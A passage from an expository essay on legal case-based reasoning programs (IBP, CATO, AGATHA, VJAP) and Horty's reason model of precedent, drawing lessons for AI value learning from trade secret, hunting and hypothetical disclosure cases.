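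IBP makes the problem smaller by dividing it into issues. Ashley and Brüninghaus took the structure from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. A plaintiff wins if

In Issue-Based Prediction's model, a trade secret claim succeeds if the information was valuable, the plaintiff kept it secret, and the defendant either used improper means or both used the information and had a confidential relationship with the plaintiff.

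This formula is IBP's *logical model*, and it contains five issues. If each issue had three factors for each side, there would be 8 × 8 = 64 possible conflicts per issue and 320 in total. The total stays this small only because IBP treats the issues separately. If a valuable secret could make up for weak evidence of improper means, the program would again have to compare combinations across issues, and the number would rise steeply.

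IBP also distinguishes factors by strength. A *knock-out factor* describes behavior that trade secret law plainly condemns or encourages, and it must raise the favored side's chance of winning by at least 80% over the baseline. A *weak factor* raises it by less than 20%. If these percentages are relative increases and defendants win 40% of all cases, a defendant's knock-out factor needs a win rate of at least 72%. But a plaintiff's knock-out factor, starting from a 60% baseline, would need an impossible 108%, so the percentages are presumably calculated in some other way.

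The prediction then goes roughly as follows:

1. IBP assigns the factors in the new case to issues. An issue with only weak factors does not count as raised.
2. If all the factors on an issue favor one side, that side wins the issue.
3. If they conflict, IBP searches for precedents with the same factors on that issue. If the same side won all of them, it wins the issue here too.
4. If the precedents are split, IBP takes the majority's side and tries to explain away the exceptions. An exception with a knock-out factor that the new case lacks is one it can explain away. If exceptions remain, the program abstains on the issue.
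5. If no precedent has all the relevant factors, IBP drops some of them and searches again.
6. The logical model combines the results for the separate issues into a prediction.

In *Bribed*, the only factor on improper means is bribery, so the plaintiff wins that issue without any precedent. On secrecy, the two factors, security measures and disclosure to outsiders, favor opposite sides. *Deceived* contains both factors and the plaintiff won, so it supports the plaintiff again. The plaintiff in *NoMeasures* took no security measures, so that case is not a counterexample on this issue, though it looked like one when whole cases were compared.

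The remaining issue is whether the information was valuable even though competitors could reverse-engineer the product. Bench-Capon cites *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The defendants argued that others could easily duplicate the recipe. The court weighed this as evidence but found that it did not rule out a trade secret. *Mason* involved a breach of confidence but no bribery, which would be a distinction if whole cases were compared but makes no difference to the issue of value. Dividing cases by issue therefore also increases the number of useful precedents, since a case can be a good guide to one issue even if it is irrelevant to the others.

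Two earlier programs had used parts of this approach. CABARET, which Rissland built with David Skalak, dealt with the American tax deduction for a home office. It applied the rules in the statute and used precedents when the meaning of a term was in dispute. The rules narrowed the search to that term, which kept differences on other points out of the argument. GREBE, by Karl Branting, covered compensation for injured workers in Texas. It stored judges' explanations of why each legal requirement was or was not satisfied, and it could combine parts of different judges' explanations. A value learner that did the same would store separate reasons for separate parts of a judgment, whereas a preference label covers the whole answer.

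### How well IBP predicts

Brüninghaus and Ashley compared IBP with other programs on 186 trade secret cases. These included versions of HYPO and CATO that made predictions, and several standard learning algorithms. One of the algorithms was naive Bayes, which treats each factor as a separate piece of evidence and combines their probabilities. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues reproduce these results:

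| Program | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct, all cases | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91% | 92% |
| Naive Bayes | 161 | 25 | 0 | 87% | 87% |
| CATO | 152 | 19 | 22 | 78% | 89% |
| HYPO | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68% | 93% |

CATO's counts add up to 193 rather than 186, so at least one of them must be wrong, and its percentages are approximate.

IBP's accuracy is reported as either 91.4% or 91.8%, and both figures appear to be right because they come from different sets of cases. The first is 170 correct predictions out of 186. The second comes from *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2009), and corresponds to 169 correct out of 184. The best of the learned programs in that test derived rules from the data and reached 88%. IBP's lead of about seven correct predictions is modest for a collection of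 this size.

HYPO's result depends on how one treats abstentions. It answered 136 cases and was right in 93% of them, slightly better than IBP. If it had flipped a coin in the other 50, it would have got about 25 of those right, raising its total to 152, or 82%. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues note that a court cannot abstain, so a program that predicts court decisions should at least guess. A value learner can sometimes ask a person instead, which is better than guessing. A program that flags the 50 cases its precedents don't settle could therefore be more useful to it than one that answers every case without flagging the doubtful ones. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to HYPO and CATO, since their designers did not build them to make predictions.

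The precedents contribute to IBP's performance. When Brüninghaus and Ashley ran the logical model without them, it abstained in 38 cases and its accuracy was 73%. The model can apply the formula when all the factors on an issue favor the same side, but it needs precedents to resolve conflicts.

### Who supplies the factors?

All the programs in the test received cases that people had turned into lists of factors. IBP and naive Bayes used the same lists, so this does not explain IBP's lead. But naive Bayes got 87% right with no hierarchy, logical model or arguments, which suggests that much of the difficulty of predicting a case lies in describing it as a list of factors, which people had done before any program ran.

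Analysts may also know who won when they write the description. Applying "security measures" requires judging whether the plaintiff did enough, and an analyst who has read the court's decision may be more likely to say so if the plaintiff won. This bias can inflate the results even when it is unintentional.

The structure above the factors raises a similar problem. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues report that a logic program translated directly from CATO's hierarchy decided 25 of 32 test cases correctly. After researchers reread the courts' decisions in the cases it got wrong and revised the program, it decided 31 of the same 32 correctly. The revisions may well be improvements, since they were based on what the courts had written. But the second score measures how well the program fits cases that were used to revise it, so testing how well it predicts would require new cases.

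Bench-Capon's treatment of *Bribed* depends on a revision of this kind. In the logical model he started from, security measures are relevant to whether the plaintiff kept the information secret but not to whether it was valuable. Nothing then opposes the argument that reverse engineering made the information worthless, so the plaintiff loses. Bench-Capon adds a link from security measures to value because that seems to match the decision in *Mason*. His reading is reasonable, but the plaintiff now wins only because of one link that Bench-Capon drew by hand.

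Courts also introduce new considerations over time. The Supreme Court did not mention privacy in *Carroll v. United States*, which created the automobile exception to the warrant requirement, but stressed it in later cases such as *South Dakota v. Opperman*. An analyst who describes *Carroll* with a privacy factor attributes to the Court a concern it did not express, but leaving the factor out makes *Carroll* hard to compare with later cases. A developer who adds a new principle to a constitution and then applies it to old preference data would face the same choice.

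Factors are still useful. Because the model is written down, Bench-Capon could find the missing link, and other people can object to his repair. An equivalent gap in a reward model would be much harder to find. But CATO needed 26 factors and years of expert work for one narrow area of law, and nobody knows how many factors a general-purpose assistant would need.

### Finding factors in text

Brüninghaus and Ashley tried to automate the analyst's job with a program called SMILE. It learned to recognize each factor from case summaries that people had labeled, and then passed its list of factors to IBP. To help SMILE generalize, they replaced the names of people and companies with their roles. A sentence about what Mason told Jack Daniel's became one about what a plaintiff told a defendant, which resembles sentences from other cases. They also added information about grammar, and the version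 with both changes gave IBP the most useful lists.

Ashley and Brüninghaus describe IBP's results as "quite strong" and SMILE's as "much weaker". The combined system still had some success, and they believed it was the first program to reason automatically about the texts of legal cases. SMILE had little to learn from, because a collection of fewer than 200 cases may contain only a handful of examples of a rare factor, and courts can describe the same behavior in many ways.

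Language models start with far more information about how people describe things. In 2023 Morgan Gray, Jaromir Savelka, Wesley Oliver and Ashley had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 label sentences in court opinions by the factors those sentences described. Law students then confirmed or rejected the labels. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's labels were a useful starting point for annotating opinions on a large scale.

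That study started from a list of factors written by experts. In 2024 Gray and colleagues had language models propose the list instead. The models read raw opinions and produced factors with definitions, which people then edited lightly. Those factors predicted outcomes moderately well, but not as well as factors defined by experts. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so the gap may be smaller today.

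Better models would make factors much easier to produce, but they would also replace the analyst in deciding when a factor applies. A model that labels a plaintiff's security measures as sufficient has to apply some standard of what is sufficient. If that standard comes from its earlier training, the training can influence the factor labels just as it influences an unexplained verdict. The labels are at least easier to check than such a verdict, because a reviewer can compare each one with the sentence that supports it.

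## Inferring values from decided cases

Even an accurate list of factors doesn't explain why the factors for one side should outweigh those for the other. In 1993 Donald Berman, a law professor, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, criticized HYPO for this. According to Bench-Capon, they argued that preferences between factors reflect the purposes of the law, which HYPO left out. *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) describes the challenge they posed as modeling the values at stake in a case as well as its factual similarities and differences.

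### Three hunting cases

Berman and Hafner used three old cases that American law schools often teach. In each, the defendant interfered with a plaintiff who was pursuing wild animals but had not yet caught them.

- In *Pierson v. Post* (New York, 1805), the plaintiff was hunting a fox on open land with horse and hounds when the defendant killed it and carried it off. The defendant won.
- In *Keeble v. Hickeringill* (England, 1707), the plaintiff made his living by luring wild ducks to his own pond and shooting them. The defendant fired guns to scare the ducks away, out of malice. The plaintiff won.
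- In *Young v. Hitchens* (England, 1844), both men were commercial fishermen. While the plaintiff was closing his nets, the defendant sped into the gap, spread his own net and took the fish. The defendant won.

By HYPO's test, *Keeble* is a better precedent for *Young* than *Pierson*. In both *Keeble* and *Young*, the plaintiff was earning his living and had not yet caught the animals, while *Pierson* shares only the second of these features. But the court in *Young* ruled against the plaintiff, as the court in *Pierson* had.

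The purposes of the law explain the three results better. If chasing an animal were enough to own it, every hunter who lost one could sue whoever caught it. Requiring possession prevents many of these lawsuits, which explains the result in *Pierson*. In *Keeble*, the court apparently considered protecting the plaintiff's livelihood worth some extra litigation. In *Young*, both men were earning a living, so the court had no such reason to favor the plaintiff and applied the possession rule.

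### From decisions to values and back

Ten years later, Bench-Capon and Sartor's *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values* turned this kind of explanation into a formal procedure. It treats a legal argument as a *theory* with five parts: descriptions of cases, descriptions of factors, rules, preferences between rules, and preferences between values. Each side tries to build a theory that explains the precedents and decides the new case in its favor.

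An analyst first decides which side each factor favors and which value the law promotes by favoring that side.

| Factor | Favors | Value promoted | Present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal not caught | Defendant | Fewer lawsuits | All three cases |
| Plaintiff earning a living | Plaintiff | Productive activity | *Keeble*, *Young* |
| Plaintiff on his own land | Plaintiff | Enjoyment of property | *Keeble* |
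| Defendant earning a living | Defendant | Productive activity | *Young* |

Each factor in a theory has a simple rule, such as "if the animal was not caught, find for the defendant." A lawyer can merge several rules for the same side into one with more conditions, or broaden a rule by dropping a condition. All the rules are *defeasible*, meaning a stronger rule can override them. When two rules for opposite sides apply to a case, they block each other unless the theory ranks one above the other.

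Decided cases supply the preferences. If both rules applied and the plaintiff won, the theory can explain the result by preferring the plaintiff's rule. The model then connects rules to values with an axiom:

rule 1 is preferred to rule 2 if and only if values(rule 1) are preferred to values(rule 2)

Here values(rule) is the set of values that the rule's factors promote. Because the axiom works in both directions, a court's choice between two rules shows which values the court prefers, and that preference determines the ranking of any other pair of rules that promote those values.

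To see the whole procedure, suppose that no court has decided *Young* yet.

1. The defendant cites *Pierson* and includes the rule that a plaintiff who has not caught the animal loses. No other rule opposes it, so this theory explains *Pierson* and gives *Young* to the defendant.
2. The plaintiff cites *Keeble* and adds the rule that a plaintiff who is earning a living wins. Both rules applied in *Keeble*, and the plaintiff won, so the livelihood rule must be the stronger one. By the axiom, productive activity ranks above fewer lawsuits. Both rules apply in *Young* too, so *Young* now goes to the plaintiff. The theory still explains *Pierson*, because the fox hunter was not earning a living.
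3. The defendant replies that he was earning a living as well. He merges this factor with "animal not caught" into a single rule, which promotes both productive activity and fewer lawsuits. The plaintiff's rule promotes only productive activity. The defendant argues that promoting both values is better than promoting one of them, and the axiom then ranks his merged rule above the plaintiff's. *Young* goes to the defendant. *Keeble* still goes to the plaintiff, because the defendant there was not earning a living.

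According to Bench-Capon and Sartor, Berman and Hafner thought the judges in *Young* reasoned much like this. But no precedent supports the preference in the third step, which depends on the idea that if every value is good, a set of values is better than any smaller set it contains. Bench-Capon and Sartor find that reasonable in most contexts but not all, since two values can interfere with each other.

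The values also let a theory decide cases involving factors that no court has considered. Suppose a farmer is chasing a fox that has been killing her hens, and a passerby takes it. If protecting a farm promotes productive activity, she gets the fox under the preference from *Keeble*, even though *Keeble* did not involve farms. This is an advantage over comparing factors alone, since precedents leave most conflicts between factors unresolved.

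But the result depends on how the analyst links factors to values. The dissenting judge in *Pierson* argued that fox hunting was so useful to society that the law should protect it. An analyst who agreed might add a factor for useful hunting and link it to productive activity. Under the preference inferred from *Keeble*, the plaintiff in *Pierson* would then win, but he actually lost.

### AGATHA's search for theories

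Bench-Capon and Sartor built these theories by hand. *AGATHA* (Chorley and Bench-Capon, 2006) describes a program that builds them automatically by arguing both sides of a chosen case, called the seed. The two sides take turns citing precedents, distinguishing them and offering counterexamples, and each move changes the theory. The program discards any move that does not win the seed case for the side making it. It produced ten theories from the three hunting cases. Six of them differed in content, and these included all four theories the program was meant to reproduce.

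The number of theories rises quickly with the number of precedents. With *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, the Lynchburg Lemonade case, as the seed, four precedents gave 106 theories and eight gave 2,855. To use the whole case base, AGATHA has to pick out the promising theories and ignore the rest. A companion program called ETHEL scores them on three things:

- *Simplicity.* A theory with one preference between rules gets 100 points, and each further preference reduces this by 10%. ETHEL then subtracts the percentage of preferences that are arbitrary, meaning that no case supports them. For preferences derived from a ranking of values, it subtracts only two-fifths of the percentage.
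- *Explanatory power.* This is the percentage of cases that the theory decides correctly, with half credit for abstentions. ETHEL calculates it once using only the factors in the theory and again after adding all the others, and counts both figures.
- *Position in the debate.* The total rises by 10% for each move after the first, and by another 10% if no further move is possible.

For example, a theory with two preferences, one of them arbitrary, scores 90 − 50 = 40 for simplicity. If the second preference came from a ranking of values instead, the theory would score 90 − 20 = 70.

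The trade secrets collection had 32 cases, 26 factors and five values. The results are out of 33, apparently because one case appears in two versions. Chorley and Bench-Capon compared an exhaustive search with two selective ones. One selective search, a variant of the standard A* algorithm, extends whichever theory looks best and ignores the opponent's reply. The other, an adversarial search, looks three moves ahead, as a chess program might. All the results below use *Mason* as the seed.

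| Search | Precedents available | Theories generated | Cases the best theory got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Eight, chosen by hand | 2,855 | 31 |
| A* | Only the most on point | 638 | 27 |
| A* | All | 2,427 | 31 |
| Adversarial | All | 779 | 31 |

The program produced worse theories when it could use only the most on-point precedents. This fits the experience with Issue-Based Prediction, which compares cases one issue at a time.

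The choice of seed mattered even more. *Technicon*, with four factors for the plaintiff and three for the defendant, led to a theory that got 31 cases right. *Ferranti*, with one factor for the plaintiff and four for the defendant, led to theories that got at most eight right, or 24 after ETHEL added the remaining factors. The stronger side can win a one-sided case without anyone working out how the considerations compare. The same is probably true of preference data, where a pair with an obviously better answer gives little information about how annotators trade one quality against another.

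Chorley and Bench-Capon consider AGATHA's results comparable to those of Issue-Based Prediction. But ETHEL used the same 33 cases to guide the search, so the score of 31 out of 33 measures how well a theory can fit the decisions, not how well it would predict new ones. The theory that A* built from *Mason* gets even *Mason* wrong. It implies that when others could reverse-engineer a product, the plaintiff must show that the defendant gained a competitive advantage, which Mason couldn't do. Chorley and Bench-Capon still find this plausible because the court awarded him so little in damages.

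### Values with weights

Bench-Capon and Sartor's basic model assumes that every factor promotes its value to the same degree, and that several factors promoting the same value count no more than one. Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005), in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, list both assumptions as open questions, along with how to compare two sets of values when no precedent has ranked them.

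*Modeling Purposive Legal Argumentation and Case Outcome Prediction Using Argument Schemes* (Grabmair, 2016) presents VJAP, a program that predicts the outcomes of trade secret cases by weighing how their facts affect values. These values include the owner's interests in property and confidentiality, fair competition, and the public's freedom to use public information. Each effect has a numerical weight, which VJAP learns from past cases by repeated adjustment.

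For a new case, VJAP uses argument schemes to build a graph of arguments for and against each legal issue. Some arguments are about whether the facts favoring one side outweigh those favoring the other, and VJAP cites precedents with similar tradeoffs to support or attack them. Unlike Issue-Based Prediction, VJAP can also weigh effects on one issue against effects on another. It then uses the weights to calculate a confidence value for each argument, combines these values into a prediction, and writes out the arguments in English.

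VJAP's predictions come from the arguments it prints, not from a separate learned system. But the explanation of why one effect outweighed another ends in a learned number.

Grabmair calls VJAP's accuracy "promising" compared with that of machine-learning algorithms, but adds that the case base was too small for a rigorous statistical assessment. *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes* (Grabmair, 2017) similarly describes VJAP's accuracy as competitive with that of common machine-learning models on a limited dataset. So producing arguments doesn't seem to have made VJAP much less accurate, though the evidence is limited.

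### Opposite values, same decisions

The derivation above ranks productive activity over fewer lawsuits. Bench-Capon and Sartor also give the defendant in *Young* a theory with the opposite ranking. In this theory, the plaintiff in *Keeble* won because he was both earning a living and on his own land, so the case shows only that productive activity and property *combined* outweigh fewer lawsuits. The defendant can then assume that fewer lawsuits outweigh productive activity alone. The fisherman in *Young* did not own the sea, so he loses under this theory.

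Both theories explain all three decisions. They disagree about a duck hunter like the one in *Keeble* who works on common land.

| Case | Actual winner | Productive activity ranked higher | Fewer lawsuits ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pierson* | Defendant | Defendant | Defendant |
| *Keeble* | Plaintiff | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| *Young* | Defendant | Defendant | Defendant |
| Duck hunter on common land | None | Plaintiff | Defendant |

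Replacing the rankings with weights doesn't help. Suppose the values add up, with weights p for productive activity, r for property and l for fewer lawsuits. The result in *Pierson* requires l > 0. In *Keeble*, the plaintiff's side has p + r and the defendant's has l, so p + r > l. In *Young*, the defendant's side has l + p and the plaintiff's has p, which again requires only l > 0. The weights p = 3, r = 1, l = 2 satisfy these conditions, and so do p = 1, r = 3, l = 2. On common land, the outcome depends on whether p is greater than l, which the three decisions don't determine.

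The cases may also not share a single ranking of values. The hunting cases span 137 years and two countries, and Berman and Hafner thought that purposes could change with time and place. In *The Roles of Dimensions and Values in Legal CBR*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon allow preferences between values to differ from issue to issue, even within one area of law. They add that some values don't compete, such as a secret's worth and its owner's efforts to protect it, because the law requires both.

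### Choosing between theories

Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest several criteria for choosing between rival theories. The most obvious is coverage, which means that a theory should explain as many precedents as possible, with more weight on recent decisions and higher courts. Its preferences should also be consistent with each other. Both hunting theories meet both criteria.

Simplicity doesn't separate them either, since each uses three factors, four rules and two preferences between rules. It is also a questionable guide, because a theory that leaves out a factor is easy to attack. The plaintiff's reading of *Keeble* was simple because it left out the land, and the defendant undermined it by bringing the land back in. Bench-Capon and Sartor therefore recognize a competing virtue, safety, which favors theories that take more factors into account. They say the choice between the two virtues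 depends on whether the omitted factor played a part in the original decision. Finding that out requires going back to the court's opinion.

The remaining criterion is the number of arbitrary preferences, meaning those that no precedent supports. Each theory needs one. One theory assumes that two good values together outweigh one of them alone, and the other assumes that having fewer lawsuits matters more than productive activity. The first assumption is easier to accept, so this criterion favors the theory that ranks productive activity higher.

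ETHEL also scores that theory higher for simplicity, giving it 70 points and its rival 40. But the gap exists only because ETHEL gives a smaller penalty to preferences derived from values than to other unsupported preferences. Chorley and Bench-Capon consider value-derived preferences more principled, but they concede that their scoring parameters are partly pragmatic. AGATHA can also simply assert a ranking of values that suits one side and derive a preference from it, and that preference gets the smaller penalty too.

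A more ambitious criterion is coherence, or how well the parts of a theory support one another. Bench-Capon and Sartor (2001) proposed a way to measure it, but only to compare the theories the two sides put forward, not to extract the best possible theory from the evidence. They did not attempt to define coherence precisely in their 2003 paper.

The criteria slightly favor one theory of the hunting cases. The judges' written opinions are better evidence, and Berman and Hafner argued that land ownership played no significant role in these cases. A value learner trained only on verdicts would not have the opinions as evidence.

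### Inferring rewards from behavior

Inferring values from precedents closely resembles inferring a reward function from behavior. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a researcher observes an agent's actions and looks for a reward function that would make those actions the best available. Usually many functions fit, and one that gives every outcome zero reward always fits because it makes all actions equally good. Fitting a reward model to annotators' choices is a related problem. As with the role rule and the urgency rule for disclosing a diagnosis, more examples of the same kind won't determine which reward model is correct.

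The explicit link from factors to values makes this ambiguity easier to find, though it does not remove it. Anyone who writes out the two hunting theories can see that they disagree about common land, and can ask a court or a group of annotators about that case. With two reward models, a developer would have to look for such a case by trying prompts. The link also gives critics something specific to dispute, such as whether fox hunting counts as productive activity.

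However, people choose the factors and values before any inference begins, and other choices can fit the same facts. In *Pierson*, for example, the factor "animal not caught" counts against the fox hunter. Bench-Capon and Sartor point out that an analyst could have used "plaintiff gave chase" instead, which would count in his favor. Both factors describe the same point on a scale from never seeing the animal to capturing it, and the court had to decide where on that scale a hunter's claim begins.

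## The reason model of precedent

A ranking of values can explain why a court preferred one side's factors, but it doesn't determine how far that preference binds the next court. In 1989 the legal philosopher Larry Alexander distinguished three accounts of how precedents bind: the natural, rule and result models. To see how they differ, suppose a court has approved of a nurse telling a paramedic an unconscious man's diagnosis. The man had not consented, but his health depended on the disclosure, and the court gave that urgency as its reason.

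Under the *natural model*, a later judge weighs the considerations afresh. The earlier decision is one more fact to consider, which might matter because people have come to rely on it. Under the *rule model*, the court has laid down a rule, "disclose a diagnosis when somebody's health depends on it." Later courts must apply that rule wherever it fits, unless they have the authority to overrule it. Under the *result model*, later courts must follow the decision only when the reasons for disclosure are at least as strong as they were in the paramedic's case. The court's stated reason does not bind them.

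All three models fit awkwardly with how courts use precedents. The natural model barely constrains judges. The rule model doesn't let them distinguish new cases from a precedent, so a manager with the power to fire the man would also get the diagnosis if he asked during the emergency. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a similar "strict" model, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies. The result model makes no use of the court's reason. Under it, a co-worker giving first aid falls outside the precedent because he isn't medical staff, although the court never relied on the paramedic's job.

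John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, developed a *reason model* that uses the court's reason and still lets later courts distinguish.

### From cases to priorities

HYPO and CATO kept their reasoning in algorithms, which made it hard to work out what a set of precedents logically commits a court to. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021), in *Precedential Constraint*, credit Prakken and Sartor with the step that made this possible. In 1998 they translated each case into two rules and a priority between them. For the paramedic's case, the translation is:

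- Rule 1: if somebody's health depends on it and the recipient is medical staff, disclose.
- Rule 2: if the patient has not agreed, withhold.
- Priority: rule 1 beats rule 2.

Each rule contains every factor for its side, since together they make that side's strongest argument. A court deciding a new case ranks one side's set of factors above the other's. The new ranking must not form a cycle with the existing ones, as it would if A outranked B, B outranked C and C outranked A. If neither decision would create a cycle, the court is free to choose.

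### One precedent under two models

Horty refined this idea in 2011, also drawing on work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. Horty (2025) gives a book-length account in *The Logic of Precedent*. Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, states the definitions compactly. Slightly simplified, they are:

- A *fact situation* is the set of factors present in a case.
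- A *case* consists of a fact situation, a rule and an outcome. The rule has the form "reason → outcome", where the *reason* is a set of factors for the winning side that the decision-maker considered sufficient to outweigh all the opposing factors present.
- Each case contributes to a *priority ordering*. Any set of factors that includes the reason ranks above any set made up only of opposing factors from that case.
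- A case base is *consistent* if it never ranks two sets in both directions.
- Given a consistent case base, the precedents *force* an outcome if deciding the other way, for any available reason, would make the case base inconsistent.

In Horty's version of the result model, the reason for a decision always includes every factor that favors the winning side. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) therefore treats the result model as a special case of the reason model.

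Horty writes π for the plaintiff and δ for the defendant, but the letters can stand for any two opposing verdicts. Here, let π mean disclosing the diagnosis and δ withholding it. The factors are:

- π1: somebody's health depends on the information.
- π2: the recipient is medical staff.
- δ1: the patient has not agreed.
- δ2: the recipient could use the information against the patient.

The paramedic's case has the fact situation {π1, π2, δ1}, the reason {π1} and the outcome π. The two models derive different priorities from it:

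Reason model: {π1} outranks {δ1}

Result model: {π1, π2} outranks {δ1}

Now a co-worker giving first aid asks for the diagnosis, so the factors in the new case are {π1, δ1}. The court's only possible reason to withhold the diagnosis is δ1. Withholding it for that reason would rank {δ1} above {π1}, the reverse of the priority in the reason model, so under that model the court must allow disclosure. Under the result model the court may allow or refuse disclosure, because {δ1} can outrank {π1} alone and still rank below {π1, π2}.

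If the man's manager asks instead, the fact situation is {π1, δ1, δ2}. Even under the reason model, the court can withhold the diagnosis if its reason includes δ2, because the precedent ranks urgency above the lack of consent but does not rank urgency against the danger to the man's job. If the court gave {δ1} alone as its reason, it would contradict the precedent, as in the co-worker's case.

| New case | Factors | Result model | Reason model |
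|---|---|---|---|
| Another paramedic in an emergency | π1, π2, δ1 | Disclose | Disclose |
| Co-worker giving first aid | π1, δ1 | Open | Disclose |
| Manager in an emergency | π1, δ1, δ2 | Open | Open |
| Off-duty paramedic asking about a neighbor | π2, δ1 | Open | Open |

The off-duty paramedic's case remains undecided because the court held that urgency was sufficient for disclosure, not that it was necessary. Another court could decide that a recipient's medical role is also sufficient.

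Prakken proved that a consistent case base forces an outcome in a new case if and only if some precedent with that outcome meets two conditions. The precedent's whole reason must be present in the new case, and the new case must have no opposing factor that the precedent lacked. This test is close to CATO's search for distinctions, except that a missing factor for the winning side counts as a distinction only if the court relied on it.

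In *Bribed*, the trade secret example from CATO, neither *Deceived* nor *NoMeasures* forces an outcome, whatever reasons the courts gave, because each side can point to a new factor in its favor. The reason given in *Deceived* would matter if a defendant deceived a plaintiff whose security measures were too weak to count as a factor. That plaintiff would have to win if the court decided *Deceived* on deception alone and the new case had no further factors for the defendant.

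### The freedom to distinguish

When a court lets the nurse withhold the diagnosis from the manager, it distinguishes the paramedic's case and adds a priority to the case base. How much the new decision binds later courts depends on its reason. If the reason is {δ2}, the decision also covers a case where the manager's employee had agreed to disclosure, unless agreement is itself listed as a factor favoring disclosure. If the reason is {δ1, δ2}, the decision doesn't cover that case.

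Refusing the co-worker, by contrast, would require the court to reverse a priority that an earlier court had set, which amounts to overruling the earlier decision. Horty counts this clear line between distinguishing and overruling as an advantage of his model.

Many legal theorists describe distinguishing a precedent as rewriting its rule. But a rule that every later court can rewrite doesn't seem to bind anyone. Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, answered this objection with two conditions. A later court may only narrow the rule, and the narrowed rule must still give the original outcome in the case it came from and in any others that relied on it.

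If the paramedic's case produced the rule "disclose when somebody's health depends on it," a court can add "unless the recipient could use the information against the patient." It cannot replace the rule with "disclose to medical staff," because that would also apply when there is no emergency. It also cannot add "if the patient has agreed," because the unconscious man had not agreed.

Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) proves that two apparently different models of constraint are equivalent. His book presents this as an equivalence between following the priority ordering and modifying rules under Raz's conditions. Roughly, the two agree because an exception is acceptable only if it would not have applied in the earlier case. Lack of consent was present in the paramedic's case, so making it an exception would reverse that decision, and ranking it above urgency would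 contradict it. The danger to the man's job was not present there, so a court can make it an exception or rank it above urgency.

The equivalence also helps explain Raz's conditions, which can look arbitrary because it is unclear why a court that can improve a rule should only be allowed to narrow it. Horty's answer is that the changes Raz allows are the ones that respect the priorities earlier courts have set. A value learner can therefore store the cases with their reasons and check whether a new decision is consistent with them, so nobody has to maintain a rule with an ever longer list of exceptions.

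### Reasons that come in degrees

The reason model is hard to extend to features that come in degrees. *Modifying the reason model* (Horty, 2020) reports that Horty's first extension to such features, called dimensions, unexpectedly turned out to be equivalent to the result model.

A trade secret case shows how this can happen. Suppose a plaintiff with security measures at level five of HYPO's eight levels wins because the defendant saved at least two years of development time. The next case is identical except that the security measures are at level four. This difference shouldn't matter, since security measures played no part in the first court's reason. But the second court can find for the defendant because the measures were "no better than level four." That reason didn't apply in the precedent, so the court can rank it above the two years saved without contradicting the first decision.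 A court can do the same with any dimension on which the new case is even slightly weaker for the plaintiff. The precedent then binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the plaintiff on every dimension, as in the result model.

Horty responded by modifying the reason model. Prakken proposes an alternative that needs less information. He points out that it is often hard to say whether a particular value, such as ten disclosures, favors the plaintiff or the defendant. His version only requires an analyst to say which side benefits as the value rises or falls. He describes it as less expressive but arguably easier to apply.

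Bench-Capon and Atkinson would keep degrees out of the priority ordering. They divide the reasoning into two stages, each with its own kind of precedent. A court first decides which factors the facts support, then weighs those factors. An *ascription precedent* settles whether certain facts amount to a factor. In *Emery v. Marcan*, for example, the court held that showing drawings of parts to a limited number of outsiders did not necessarily destroy their secrecy. A *preference precedent* settles which factors prevail. They also describe a *framework precedent*, which establishes the issues that a court must consider.

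The separation seems useful for value learners too, because a preference label doesn't show why two annotators disagree. They may disagree about whether a manager could use a diagnosis against an employee, or agree that he could but disagree about whether that outweighs the emergency.

### What to record between facts and verdict

Bench-Capon and Atkinson also apply Horty's model to each legal issue separately instead of to whole cases. Horty and Ilaria Canavotto, another philosopher at Maryland, think a decision can also bind later courts through the steps between the basic factors and the issues. Bench-Capon disagrees. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* (2023), Canavotto and Horty defend their view with an example about two parents, Jo and Jack, and their children, Emma and Max.

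Emma asks Jo for ice cream. She has folded her clothes and turned in her homework, but she has thrown toys on the floor and been inattentive in class. Jo reasons that Emma behaved at home, because folding her clothes counts as tidying her room, but misbehaved at school, because she was inattentive. Jo decides that behavior at home matters more, so Emma gets ice cream.

Max then asks Jack. Max has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, so he shares no basic factors with Emma. But like Emma, he behaved at home and misbehaved at school. If Jo's intermediate conclusions count, Jack has to say yes. If the family records only that folding clothes outweighed throwing toys and being inattentive, Jack is free to refuse, because that record contains nothing about beds or interruptions.

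Bench-Capon objects that intermediate factors are not part of the law. Legislation and leading cases establish the issues, but the people who build programs like CATO draw the intermediate levels. He writes that "there is no suggestion that judges use these hierarchies." Canavotto and Horty concede that he may be right about trade secrets, but they are interested in normative reasoning more generally. They argue that people often agree about intermediate steps, for example, that making the bed is part of tidying a room.

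A shortened record can also constrain later decisions too much. Suppose Emma folded her clothes, turned in her homework and was inattentive in class. This time Jo concludes that Emma behaved at school, because she turned in her homework, and grants the ice cream because Emma behaved at home. In Canavotto and Horty's shortened version, folding clothes outranks being inattentive. If Max then folds his clothes and is inattentive but doesn't turn in any homework, Jack must give him ice cream under the shortened record, while Jo's full explanation lets Jack refuse because Max misbehaved at school.

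Bench-Capon would avoid this by including the homework in Jo's reason. Canavotto and Horty reply that Jo wasn't rewarding Emma for homework, which Jo expects anyway. The homework was an *enabler*, something that stops the inattention from counting against the ice cream but isn't itself a reason for it. They acknowledge that the standard reason model has no place for enablers.

Bench-Capon's position seems sensible for a field of law in which judges have never endorsed the intermediate steps. But a developer collecting new decisions can ask people which steps they accept. This seems worth doing, because a short reason such as "she folded her clothes" can lead a system to generalize too little in one of the ice cream cases and too much in another.

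### Building norms case by case

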